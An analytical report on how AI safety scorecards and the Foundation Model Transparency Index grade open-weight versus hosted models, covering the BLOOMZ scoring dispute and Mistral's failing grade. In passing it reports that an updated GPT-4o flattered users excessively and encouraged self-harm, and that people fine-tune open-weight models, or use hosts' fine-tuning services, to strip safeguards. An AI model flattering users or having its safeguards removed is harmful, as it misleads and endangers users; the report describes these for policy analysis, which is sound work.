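# How AI safety scorecards assume that models are hosted, and how to score downloadable models fairly

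## Safety scorecards and the two ways of releasing a model

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison of how carefully the companies that build large AI models handle the risks of their products. It gives each company a grade or a number. The scorers use a rubric, which is a fixed list of criteria that they apply to every company. Each criterion, which some scorecards call an indicator, covers one matter, such as whether the company lets outsiders test a model before release or whether it acts against customers who use the model for fraud.

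Nonprofits, university researchers and private individuals all publish such scorecards. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Because competition may reward profit over safety, the institute aims to put companies' reputations at stake by making their safety practices visible and comparable (Future of Life Institute, 2026). In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score how much companies disclose about their models, hoping to help policymakers, journalists, business clients, consumers and investors. They say the first edition, from 2023, influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's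 grades in July in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), noting that they rest largely on public documents and that four of the nine companies had not answered the institute's survey.

Scorers combine criteria into a total in different ways. Wan and colleagues give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Other rubrics weight criteria unequally, as in a grading sheet on risk identification from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for justifying the risks it left out. These two criteria count equally, so Anthropic scored 30% for the group. The group makes up 40% of the mark for risk identification, which makes up 25% of the total. The literature criterion is half of the group, so it accounts for 5% of the total score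 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

For the institute's 2026 index, reviewers read the evidence, judged for themselves which indicators mattered most, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each of six domains and then averaged the domain grades.

The scoring method determines how much one badly fitting criterion can lower a company's score. In a count, the company loses one point. With fixed shares, anyone can calculate the loss. Outsiders cannot calculate it for the institute's index, because the reviewers decide what to emphasize and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some scorecard makers have limited confidence in their own totals. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who built the scorecard AI Lab Watch, admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described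 the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

### One request, two kinds of release

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and people can use the model only through a service such as a chat website or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the code.

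Suppose someone wants a hosted model's help with a program that steals passwords. The person first needs an account, and the developer may check who is asking for one. A filter, often a smaller model that can recognise abuse, reads the request. If the request passes, the main model answers or refuses, depending on its training. Another filter reads the answer before the user sees it. The service logs the exchange, and staff or software may later find a pattern of such requests and close the account. OpenAI (2025) describes a system like this, in which classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time and people also review material.

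Now let the same person download an open-weight model and run it at home or on a rented machine.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer grants it and can refuse it | Running the model takes no account |
| Input filter | The developer runs it | The developer may supply one; the user can switch it off |
| The model's own refusals | The developer sets them and can change them at any time | The developer sets them before release; the user can remove them |
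| Output filter | The developer runs it | The developer may supply one; the user can switch it off |
| Logs | The developer can read them | Any logs stay with the user |
| Ban | The developer closes the account | There is nothing to close |

Only the refusals are part of the weights, and the developer loses control of them on the day of release. A user can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A filter that comes with the download is still useful because it guards against accidents and unskilled abusers, and other companies can build on it.

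People also use open-weight models through hosting companies such as Together AI or Groq, without downloading anything. The hosting company can then have accounts, filters, logs and bans, but the developer is not involved in running them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a scorecard on how openly providers announce changes to models already in service, scores seven hosting companies separately from nine developers.

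The same developer can host some models and publish the weights of others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI has also published the weights of smaller models under the name gpt-oss. In the accompanying document, it warned that it could not add protections or revoke access after release, and that some users would have to replicate the safeguards around its hosted models themselves. OpenAI called this document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems.

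The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in both ways. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, reports that selected security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Access through an API came next, and Z.AI published the full weights last.

### Four controls and what a download does to them

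Four controls recur in safety rubrics and lean on hosting to different degrees: monitoring, staged access, usage enforcement and incident response.

Monitoring means watching for abuse in how people use a model. A host can act on what it sees. OpenAI, for example, said its monitoring for Astra can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Once people download a model, the developer cannot directly see how they use it. Tse and colleagues note that the developer then cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source.

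With staged access, a developer first opens a model to a few trusted users and gives more people access later. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, had access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities at first. The release of GLM-5.3 shows that a developer of open-weight models can also work in stages and change its plans between them, although the last stage gives everyone access at once.

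Usage enforcement covers the rules a developer sets for users and the penalties for breaking them. For a downloaded model, the rules remain as licence terms, but the developer has little ability to enforce them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes.

When a flaw or harm comes to light, a developer may respond by warning users and authorities, repairing the model or withdrawing it. Warnings work for either kind of release. A repair to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and withdrawal doesn't work because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged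 self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can take down its own download page, and the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that this can still slow the spread. But existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on. A developer can therefore publish a hosted model's weights later, but cannot turn an open-weight model back into a hosted one.

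### A test for deployment assumptions

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework because an earlier one, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, assumed in many places that the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. A scorecard criterion can contain the same unstated premise about how a model reaches its users. This report calls that premise a deployment assumption.

A thought experiment can show whether a criterion assumes that models are hosted. Suppose two equally careful developers have identical models, equally good staff, the same tests and the same rules for users, but one hosts its model and the other publishes the weights. If the publisher could still earn the same score as the host, the criterion does not assume hosting.

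The criterion "bans accounts that break its rules" assumes that the model is hosted. The host can find offenders in its logs, ban them and get full marks. The publisher has put the same rules in its licence and would enforce them just as strictly, but it gets zero because people who run the model on their own machines have no accounts to ban. By contrast, the publisher can meet the criterion "tests the model for help with biological weapons before release". It may need harder tests, since others can modify its model, but it can run them. A criterion assumes hosting only if publishers cannot meet it, not if they merely tend to neglect it.

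Some rubrics deliberately treat models differently depending on how they are released. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, a model with open weights gets three points for access to its weights, while a closed model with an API gets at most two. These points clearly measure openness rather than how careful the developer is. Abraham and Bucknall explicitly exclude open-weight releases that have no hosted service, because silent updates, as they define them, happen only in hosted deployment.

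It is reasonable to argue that a safety scorecard should penalize a publisher for being unable to ban users, because the publisher gave up that power by choosing to publish the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse in an open-weight model, and that developers should set their limits lower for such releases. This supports a criterion on the decision to publish much better than it supports the criterion on bans, which ignores how dangerous the model is. Under the ban criterion, a small model that adds almost nothing to what existing tools can do loses as many points as one that could help to build a weapon.

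Scorers who overlook a criterion's assumption about deployment can mark a developer down for lacking a control that cannot exist for its release. If five of a rubric's 20 equally weighted criteria require such controls, like banning users, a company that only publishes weights could never score above 75%, and readers would probably attribute the missing quarter to negligence.

Scorecards can also credit a developer for a control that covers only its own service. Suppose a company hosts a model, also publishes its weights, and bans a user for fraud. The user then downloads the weights and continues the fraud. A scorer who checks only whether the company bans offenders will award full marks. The ban may still have some effect, since the largest models need computing power and expertise that few people have at home, but the user could also turn to another hosting company. Hosted controls can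 fail too. Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosts offer. A host can close the account of a customer who does this, but a developer has no way to cut off someone who owns a downloaded copy.

### Company, flagship or single release

Scorers can grade a company, its flagship model or a single release, and the choice affects which error is likely. If they grade OpenAI as a company, it gets credit for its bans, and that credit appears to cover gpt-oss too. If they grade only its flagship, the credit is accurate, but readers learn nothing about gpt-oss. Scoring each release separately would show the difference, but it would take much more work, and the table would give no single answer to which company is the most careful.

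Wan and colleagues score one flagship model per company. In their 2025 edition, five of the 13 flagships had open weights. Mistral is known for its open-weight models, but the model scored was Mistral Medium 3, which customers could use only through an API. A company's reputation for openness is therefore not a reliable guide to whether its scored model has open weights.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies. Some of its evidence is about their flagship models, including results on safety benchmarks, while its indicators on whistleblowing and company structure cover the whole firm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* therefore advised business readers to use the grades more for judging suppliers than for ranking products.

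Scorers can also grade companies' written safety frameworks, as the nonprofit SaferAI did in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers areas such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

An investor or a regulator may well want a grade for the company, but an engineer about to download a model needs a score for that release. If a high company grade rests partly on filters, logs and bans, it overstates the safety of the download, which lacks those protections.

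## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the dispute over BLOOMZ

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, and within the month critics accused them of judging downloadable models as if they were hosted services. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that other people build products on. The index measures disclosure, so a developer earns a point for telling the public something specific about its model, even if the information is not reassuring.

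For the 2023 edition, the team wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators in three domains. The 32 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power, 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 35 "downstream" indicators covered distribution, rules for users and effects on society. The team collected public information on ten developers, scored each on one flagship model and let the developers contest their marks before publication. The average was 37 points and the highest score 54, according to Wan and colleagues in the 2025 edition. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, whose flagships had open weights, generally did better than the others, often because they disclosed more about data, labour and computing.

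Hugging Face's entry was BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of the multilingual model BLOOM. On the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron used it to illustrate what they thought was wrong with the index. They disclosed that each of them had worked on the BLOOMZ project or belonged to an institution that took part. They also objected to the label "Hugging Face", because BLOOMZ came from BigScience, a research collaboration. Only four of its 19 authors worked at Hugging Face, compared with three each from EleutherAI and Yale.

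The critics' main objection was that the index team had confused models with hosted services. Researchers make a model once, describe it in papers and release it under a licence. A hosted service may combine several models with other software, and one company usually maintains it under its own terms of service. The critics thought many of the indicators made sense only for a service, but the team had applied them to BLOOMZ too.

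### The critics' examples

The critics' best examples are the indicators for whether a developer justifies its enforcement actions and whether it lets users appeal them. BigScience cannot ban anyone who runs BLOOMZ on their own computer, so it has no decisions to justify or for users to appeal. It could therefore earn neither point, even though a developer that hosts its model and has the same attitude to fairness could earn both.

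The critics made a similar complaint about user data. They counted more than ten questions that presume a developer stores and sells it, and wrote that BLOOMZ failed seven of them. BigScience had no such data from people who ran BLOOMZ on their own machines.

Other indicators covered the fraction of applications in each market sector and the number of people the model affected. The critics wrote that Hugging Face had no way of knowing these things. Finding out would have meant secretly monitoring users, which they considered a serious breach of trust and perhaps technically impossible. They were right that a publisher knows much less about this than a host. But a host's knowledge is also incomplete, because its business customers may build the model into their own products and not report how many people use them. Wan and colleagues say that all ten developers were opaque about downstream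 impact in 2023. These indicators probably did little to put BLOOMZ behind its hosted rivals, since the hosts earned few of the points.

The example of permitted users is weaker. The critics first list it among the questions that are "nonsensical for a research project". They then complain that BLOOMZ lost points for not stating its permitted users and model behaviours, although its licence covers both. If the licence specifies permitted users, the question does apply to a downloadable model, and the scorers missed the answer. A publisher can name permitted users as easily as a host can. It only has trouble keeping other people out, which this indicator did not cover. The critics believed the scorers had wrongly withheld at least seven points over licences and terms of this kind.

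### What the rescoring measures

The critics found more than ten questions inapplicable to BLOOMZ, or to any research model with a permissive licence. Their corrected scoring gave BLOOMZ 85%. The highest published score in that edition was 54, so the correction added at least 31 points and would have put BLOOMZ far ahead of every other model.

Questions that assume hosting can explain only part of this. If BLOOMZ had failed a dozen such questions, awarding it all those points would have raised its total to 66 at most, leaving 19 or more points to explain. Some of the remaining corrections concern plain mistakes. The critics report, for example, that the scorers marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used for training, although the BLOOMZ paper gives this information and the model's documentation links to the paper. They describe a similar error over training data. If they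 are right, BLOOMZ deserved those points, but a hosted model could have lost them in the same way.

The 85% figure is also somewhat uncertain. People close to the project produced it, and *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), an earlier version of the critique, gave 87%. The critics made other corrections too, and later said they regretted having first overlooked that the index gives a point for full access to a model.

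That point led to a separate argument about how much openness should count. The index team told the critics that publishing weights helps a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, which OpenAI hosts, had satisfied five of the six. Publishing weights therefore earned a developer one extra point, and giving access to training data could earn two more. Three points in 100 seemed far too few to people who regard open weights and data as the foundation of transparency. One can agree with them that the index undervalues openness and still accept that it doesn't assume every developer runs a service, since it treats hosts and publishers alike on the other 97 points.

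### The index team's reply

The critique also quotes the index team's reply on user data, which was that a developer gets the points if it states that it does not store or sell such data. The critics still thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not disclaiming in advance every practice that someone might ask about.

The team's position has considerable merit. In an index of disclosure, "we keep no user data" is useful information, and stating it takes only one sentence. Scorers cannot infer it from open weights, because a developer that publishes weights may also run a service that collects user data. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its model R1 but also runs a chatbot, and its privacy policy says that it may collect prompts, uploaded files and chat histories. The policy appears in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that publishes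 the index.

But the critics' complaint about timing was fair. In 2023 the team worked from documents that were already public, so BigScience would have had to write the sentence before knowing anyone would look for it. Developers could contest their marks, which reduces the problem, but a company with a policy department can do so more easily than a research collaboration that has finished its work. The critics called the index "mostly a pay-to-win game" because a developer could raise its score by hiring people to write documentation for each item.

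The reply explains how a publisher can earn points on user data, but it doesn't address the other examples, which are appeals and the number of people affected. The critics have the better case on those, but the team's rule on user data is sound, provided that developers learn of it before scoring.

Later editions partly addressed this. In 2024 the team kept the 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports addressing each one, which gave them a clear place to say what they do not do. The average score rose to 58, and several companies explained how they enforce their usage policies. The team also leaves out developers that are not companies, such as nonprofits and universities, arguing that their practices naturally differ, so a collaboration like BigScience would probably not be scored today. This spares such projects an unfair score, but a company that only publishes weights could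 still receive one.

### How the 2025 edition words its questions

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index for 2025, with Lambert among the outside reviewers. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are based on older ones and nine are unchanged. The team dropped the indicators on justifying enforcement and allowing appeals, and now asks for enforcement statistics and for differences in policy between regions. They replaced questions about market sectors and people affected with questions mainly about the products and customers that use the model.

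Some questions now cover only usage that the developer can see. One is about the shares of usage that come from consumers and from businesses "across all distribution channels for which the developer has usage data". Another, with the same condition, is about which five businesses use the model most. A distribution channel can be an API or a site from which people download the weights. According to the scoring notes, a channel may arise without the developer's knowledge, for instance when someone copies the weights to another site.

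The team attaches no such condition to other questions, such as those requesting statistics on enforcement of the acceptable use policy and the measures that prevent theft of the weights. Under the full scoring notes, which Stanford CRFM prints in the companies' reports, a developer can often earn the point by stating that it does no such enforcement or has no such measures, even though both questions seem to be written for a developer that guards its model and polices its users.

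| 2025 indicator | Full answer that earns the point | Negative answer that also earns it | DeepSeek's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement frequency | Counts of violations or penalties | "We do not enforce our policy" | 0 |
| Enforcement process | How the developer detects, reviews and responds to violations | "We use no such methods" | 1 |
| Theft of weights | Specific steps to protect the weights | "We take no such steps" | 0 |
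| Permitted users | Who may and may not use the model | "There are no restrictions" | 1 |
| Largest business users | The top five | "We have no access to this data" | 0 |
| Amount of usage | Monthly queries on each of the top five channels | None given | 0 |

With these notes, a company that only publishes weights can earn the point for enforcement frequency by admitting that it enforces nothing. The indicator therefore contains no deployment assumption, even though the question sounds as if it does. The same goes for theft. Once the weights of a flagship are public, nobody needs to steal them, and the developer can say that it does not protect them. (Before release the question makes sense for a publisher too, since a thief could get hold of a model that the developer has not finished testing.)

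An index of disclosure can reasonably give credit for negative answers. A host that publishes its bans every quarter and a publisher that admits it does no enforcement have both disclosed their practices, so both get the point. A safety scorecard could not do the same, because it would be rewarding a developer for lacking a safeguard.

The indicator on the amount of usage still assumes that the developer hosts the model. It requires the number of monthly queries on each of the top five channels, and the notes make no exception for a developer that cannot count them. DeepSeek named three channels for R1: its own API and two sites where people can download the weights. The scorers noted that one of the sites, Hugging Face, displays download counts, but they gave DeepSeek zero because it had not reported monthly queries. DeepSeek could have counted queries to its API, but not those that people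 run on their own machines. The notes also require a dataset that classifies users' queries, again with no exception for a developer without usage data.

The team does have a more general rule for missing information. A developer can earn a point by saying it lacks the information and naming the party it relies on to provide it. This works well for energy use, where a cloud company may have the figures. But nobody has the total number of queries to a downloaded model, so its publisher has no party to name.

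### Points for a service that the download lacks

DeepSeek also got credit for a control that covers only its own service. It earned the point for its enforcement process because the user agreement for its chatbot threatens offenders with warnings, suspensions and bans. The same report records that DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which prohibits no uses, so a user banned from the chatbot can download R1 and carry on without breaking the licence. The point accurately reflects what DeepSeek disclosed, but readers would be wrong to take it as a description of the downloadable model.

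DeepSeek's zeros need similar care. It scored zero for enforcement frequency, but this had little to do with its open weights, because it runs accounts and could have published how many it bans. It could have scored on theft with one sentence saying that it did not protect the weights.

Companies seldom publish lists of what they don't do, so such sentences are rare in public documents. They appear when someone fills in a form that asks for them. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports in 2025. The index team compiled the other six from public sources, including DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek responded to its draft scores. On average, the compiled reports scored about half as high as the companies' own. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies included information that had not been public or was hard to find, but companies that declined to write a report may also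 be less open in general. Either way, a rule that rewards negative statements helps only the developers that make them.

### Open and closed developers in the 2025 results

Five companies had flagship models with open weights in 2025: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. They averaged 50 points, while the eight companies with closed flagships averaged 35. Wan and colleagues report that the open developers averaged higher in all three domains and that the largest part of their lead came from the upstream domain.

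The open developers' scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66, for an average of 81. Meta scored 31, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. These three averaged 30, so without IBM and AI21 Labs the open group's average would have been lower than the closed group's. The median score was 32 for all five open developers and 37 for the closed developers.

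Besides releasing open weights, those two companies both sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are building on, and both wrote their own reports. Writer, a closed developer that also sells to businesses and wrote its own report, scored 72. The type of customer and the effort a company put into its report may explain the high scores better than open weights do.

The open group's higher average does not show that the questions are fair to publishers. Critics of the first edition knew that open models had scored higher, but believed they had done so despite a bias against them, and took this as a sign of how much more transparent they were. A group can gain many points on training data and still lose some on questions written for hosts. Those losses are not visible in the total, or in a lead that comes mostly from the upstream domain, where hosting hardly matters.

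The downstream questions are a better place to look. Wan and colleagues publish each company's percentage for six groups of them, from which one can work out separate averages for open and closed developers:

| Downstream questions | Open (5 companies) | Closed (8 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 80% | 59% |
| Impact | 34% | 25% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 40% | 45% |
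| Acceptable use policy | 64% | 73% |
| Usage data | 20% | 28% |
| Mitigations for downstream use | 64% | 83% |

The closed developers scored higher in four of the six groups, including usage data and enforcement. Over all 33 indicators in the table, they averaged 16.4 points and the open developers 15.8. If the open developers did lead in the downstream domain as a whole, their lead must have come from its three remaining indicators, which cover accountability.

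We would expect this pattern if some questions favoured hosts, but it is weak evidence that they do. IBM, with open weights, satisfied every indicator on monitoring and mitigations and four of the five on usage data. Alibaba and DeepSeek lowered the open averages by scoring zero on both usage data and monitoring, and xAI lowered the closed averages in the same way. Publishers of open weights can do much of what the index counts as monitoring, such as offering rewards for reported flaws or explaining how outsiders should report them, so a zero there reflects a company's lack of disclosure more than its form of release. The groups are also small, with five companies in one and eight in the other, so a single company that discloses a lot can shift an average by several points.

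The individual indicators are more informative than these averages, because a reader can check whether a company without a service could earn each point. The 2025 index does fairly well on this check. Its notes deal with most of the obvious cases, and the main exception among those discussed here is the amount of usage. A publisher that could not earn the points for the amount of usage and the dataset of queries would lose only two points out of 100, while open and closed developers differ by 15 on average.

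### Mistral's closed flagship

Mistral counted among the closed developers because the team scored it on Mistral Medium 3, which is available only through an API. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page also lists the model as closed and gives its release date as 7 May 2025, the month for which the index team selected flagships.

Mistral scored 55 in 2024, when its report described an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, but only 18 in 2025. Part of the fall came from switching from an open flagship to a closed one, which lost Mistral the point for open weights. But the questions had also changed, and Mistral no longer wrote its own report.

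Mistral's policy on training data also matters more than the change of model. The company scored zero on the upstream domain in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page on which Mistral says that it does not communicate about the training datasets of its open or commercial models. IBM earned the first upstream point by naming four ways it acquires data, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. Mistral could have done the same for a closed model, and under its stated policy it would probably have refused even for an open one.

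Mistral's "closed" label soon went out of date. In December 2025, the month the index appeared, the company released Mistral Large 3 with open weights and described it in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) as its most capable model so far. If the team had counted Mistral as an open developer with the same 18 points, the open average would have fallen from 50 to 45 and the closed average would have risen from 35 to 37, cutting the gap between the two groups by about half.

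## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and Mistral's failing grade

Mistral ranked last of nine companies, with an F, in the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its flagship at the time was an open-weight model, Mistral Large 3, and the company complained that the index's method penalises open releases.

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence for the index up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators, with six on risk assessment, nine on current harms, ten on information sharing, and four each on safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. The seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

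| Company | Score | Grade | Flagship | Own safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Hosted | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Hosted | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Hosted | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Hosted | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | Open weights | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Hosted | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Hosted | Yes | No |
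| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Open weights | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Open weights | No | No |

The institute appears to round down when it turns a total back into a letter. A D- takes 0.7 points, so xAI failed by 0.05 and Mistral by 0.37. (OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table, though the accompanying text has C+.)

The three companies with open-weight flagships averaged 0.56, and the six with hosted flagships averaged 1.63. The gap is consistent with Mistral's complaint, but it would also appear if these three companies took less care than the others.

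### Mistral's objection and the case against it

Mistral told Axios that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add the safety controls they need. It said that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone also carries risk, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

The first argument holds for customers who want safeguards. A hospital that runs Mistral Large 3 on its own machines can add stricter filters than Mistral would have chosen, but a fraudster who downloads the same model will add none. The second argument concerns a benefit that the index leaves out. The institute says its current measures miss some harms because those harms are hard to quantify, and it names concentration of power as one of them. If open models reduce that harm, their developers get no marks for it.

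The first argument for deducting marks is that the company chose to give up control, which the institute notes may let malicious users create harmful versions of the model. Someone who wants to know how well the public is protected has little reason to care whether a control is missing because the company neglected it or because it chose to publish the model. If scorers excused publishers from every control they had given up, a company could also improve its grade by releasing a dangerous model.

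As with a criterion on banning users, though, the argument is weaker when the marks don't depend on how dangerous the model is. The institute recorded almost identical facts about the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3, and did not ask how much risk each release added beyond that of models people could already download. This is more of a problem because the institute does not always require companies to have a frontier model. It wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for another edition although the company had no top-ten model when the selection was made.

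Mistral also did not respond to the institute's published reasons in its statement. The Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, engage with existential risk and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It gave DeepSeek and Z.AI similar advice about frameworks and governance, and told them to set up whistleblower policies. It did not advise any of the three to withhold weights. This is evidence against the idea that Mistral failed because of its openness, but not proof, because the experts' individual grades are confidential. The indicators show where a publisher could have lost or gained marks.

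### Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning

One of the nine indicators on current harms covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. The institute distinguishes fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where the main filters stay on, from a full release of the weights, where users can disable all safeguards except tamper-resistant ones, which survive changes to the weights.

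The entries divide the companies exactly by type of release. The institute wrote that the weights of the six hosted flagships are protected, and that the companies behind the three open-weight flagships have released the full weights with no tamper-resistant safeguards.

To match the mark of an equally careful host, a publisher would need safeguards that still work after other people retrain the model. The institute's definition allows for such safeguards, but the institute found none in any of the three flagships. This puts publishers at a disadvantage, but the institute is open about it, explaining in the definition that the way a company releases its model matters. That makes the indicator a judgement on the decision to publish rather than a deployment assumption.

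The indicator is also generous to hosts. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or access to its weights, the institute assumes that the public has neither. The institute noted that Anthropic and Google, which let customers fine-tune some hosted models, have safety mitigations in place. But as Z.AI and Concordia AI point out in their framework, customers of other hosts have overridden such safeguards, so the existence of mitigations does not show that they work.

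Companies that host their flagship but publish smaller models are harder to classify. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma models had no tamper-resistant safeguards. In Summer 2026 it dropped that remark for both companies, though the new entries give no sign that either had added such safeguards, and kept it for the older or smaller open models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba. It wrote instead that OpenAI's open models support custom safety policies, which help a business that wants a filter but don't stop anyone from removing the model's refusals. An expert who read only the Summer 2026 sheet could easily have concluded that OpenAI and Google release weights more safely than Meta does.

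### Watermarks and system prompts

A watermark is a mark in a model's output that helps people recognise it as machine-made. The institute looked for watermarks in text and images, and for tools that detect them. Google's SynthID, for example, leaves a pattern in text by influencing which words the model picks as it runs. A person with a downloaded copy of a model can therefore run it without the watermark. Labels and hidden file data are just as easy to leave out.

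DeepSeek and Z.AI nevertheless got a "Yes" for watermarking, as did Alibaba. The institute based this on a 2025 Chinese national standard that requires AI services to label what their models generate, and which it said the government enforces. It offered no evidence about the three companies' own products. Even if all three comply, their services add the labels, so a person who runs GLM-5 at home can produce text without any. The "Yes" therefore gives DeepSeek and Z.AI credit for a control that their downloadable models lack.

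Mistral got "None found", as did Anthropic and xAI, which host their models. Mistral's open weights do not explain its result, because Mistral also runs a chatbot, Le Chat, and could watermark what the chatbot writes.

The indicator on system prompts, in the information-sharing domain, also assumes that companies host their models. A system prompt is the instructions a company gives its model before the user's first message. Companies earn credit for publishing the prompts in their deployed systems, because outsiders can then check how the company steers the model. Whoever runs a downloaded copy writes the system prompt, so a company that only publishes weights has no deployed prompt to disclose. It could publish a recommended one, but the institute does not specify in its definition whether that would count.

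The indicator was fair to the companies in this edition, though it could be unfair to a company without a service. All three open-weight developers also run chat services with prompts that they could publish. They got the same negative entry as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Only Anthropic and xAI had published prompts, and Anthropic's cover its website and apps but not its API.

### A privacy indicator that favours publishers

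A company can earn credit for open weights on the user privacy indicator. Half of the indicator covers whether a company trains on what users type unless they object. All nine companies do, with exceptions for some business customers, so this half does little to distinguish them. The other half covers whether people can run the company's best model privately, and the institute counts the availability of weights as evidence that they can. A hospital or law firm with its own copy doesn't have to send confidential documents to the developer.

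A host with excellent privacy rules could not match a publisher on that half. The definition mentions secure cloud arrangements as an alternative, but the table has a row only for the weights. A company that publishes weights can therefore lose marks for safeguards and gain marks for privacy in the same domain. Mistral did not mention this when it said the method penalises open releases.

However, the table seems to contain a mistake. The row on private hosting has eight entries for nine companies. If they are read in order, Meta gets a "Yes" and Mistral has no entry. But according to the fine-tuning table two pages earlier, Meta protects the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark, while Mistral has released the weights of Large 3.

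The Future of Life Institute probably carried this row over from its previous edition without updating Meta's entry or adding Mistral. That edition, from Winter 2025, graded eight companies, without Mistral, and the row's eight entries fit those companies in the same order. Meta's flagship at the time was Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download.

If so, Meta received credit for weights it had not published, and the company that complained of a bias against openness did not receive credit it was due. The error probably did little damage, because it affects half of one indicator and the experts had the correct information in the fine-tuning table.

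### Rolling back a model worldwide

The institute added an indicator on major safety incidents in this edition. It covers serious harms in which a company's products played a part and how the company responded. Question 32 of the institute's survey, which feeds into this indicator, lists five emergency measures and asks companies which of them they have in place:

- a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
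- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or restrict features, such as web browsing, worldwide
- at least one live emergency drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named person in charge and staff on call at all hours
- a 24-hour line of contact with the relevant government agencies

The first two measures work only where the company runs the model. A publisher can hold drills, write a plan and stay in touch with governments just as well as a host can. It might need these more than a host does, since it cannot recall a flawed model.

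The institute's grading sheet attributes to Alibaba Cloud an answer claiming all five measures, but Alibaba did not answer the survey. The full replies in Appendix B show that the answer came from Z.AI. OpenAI described its own arrangements and cited its return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, while Anthropic referred to its published policies. The appendix contains no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

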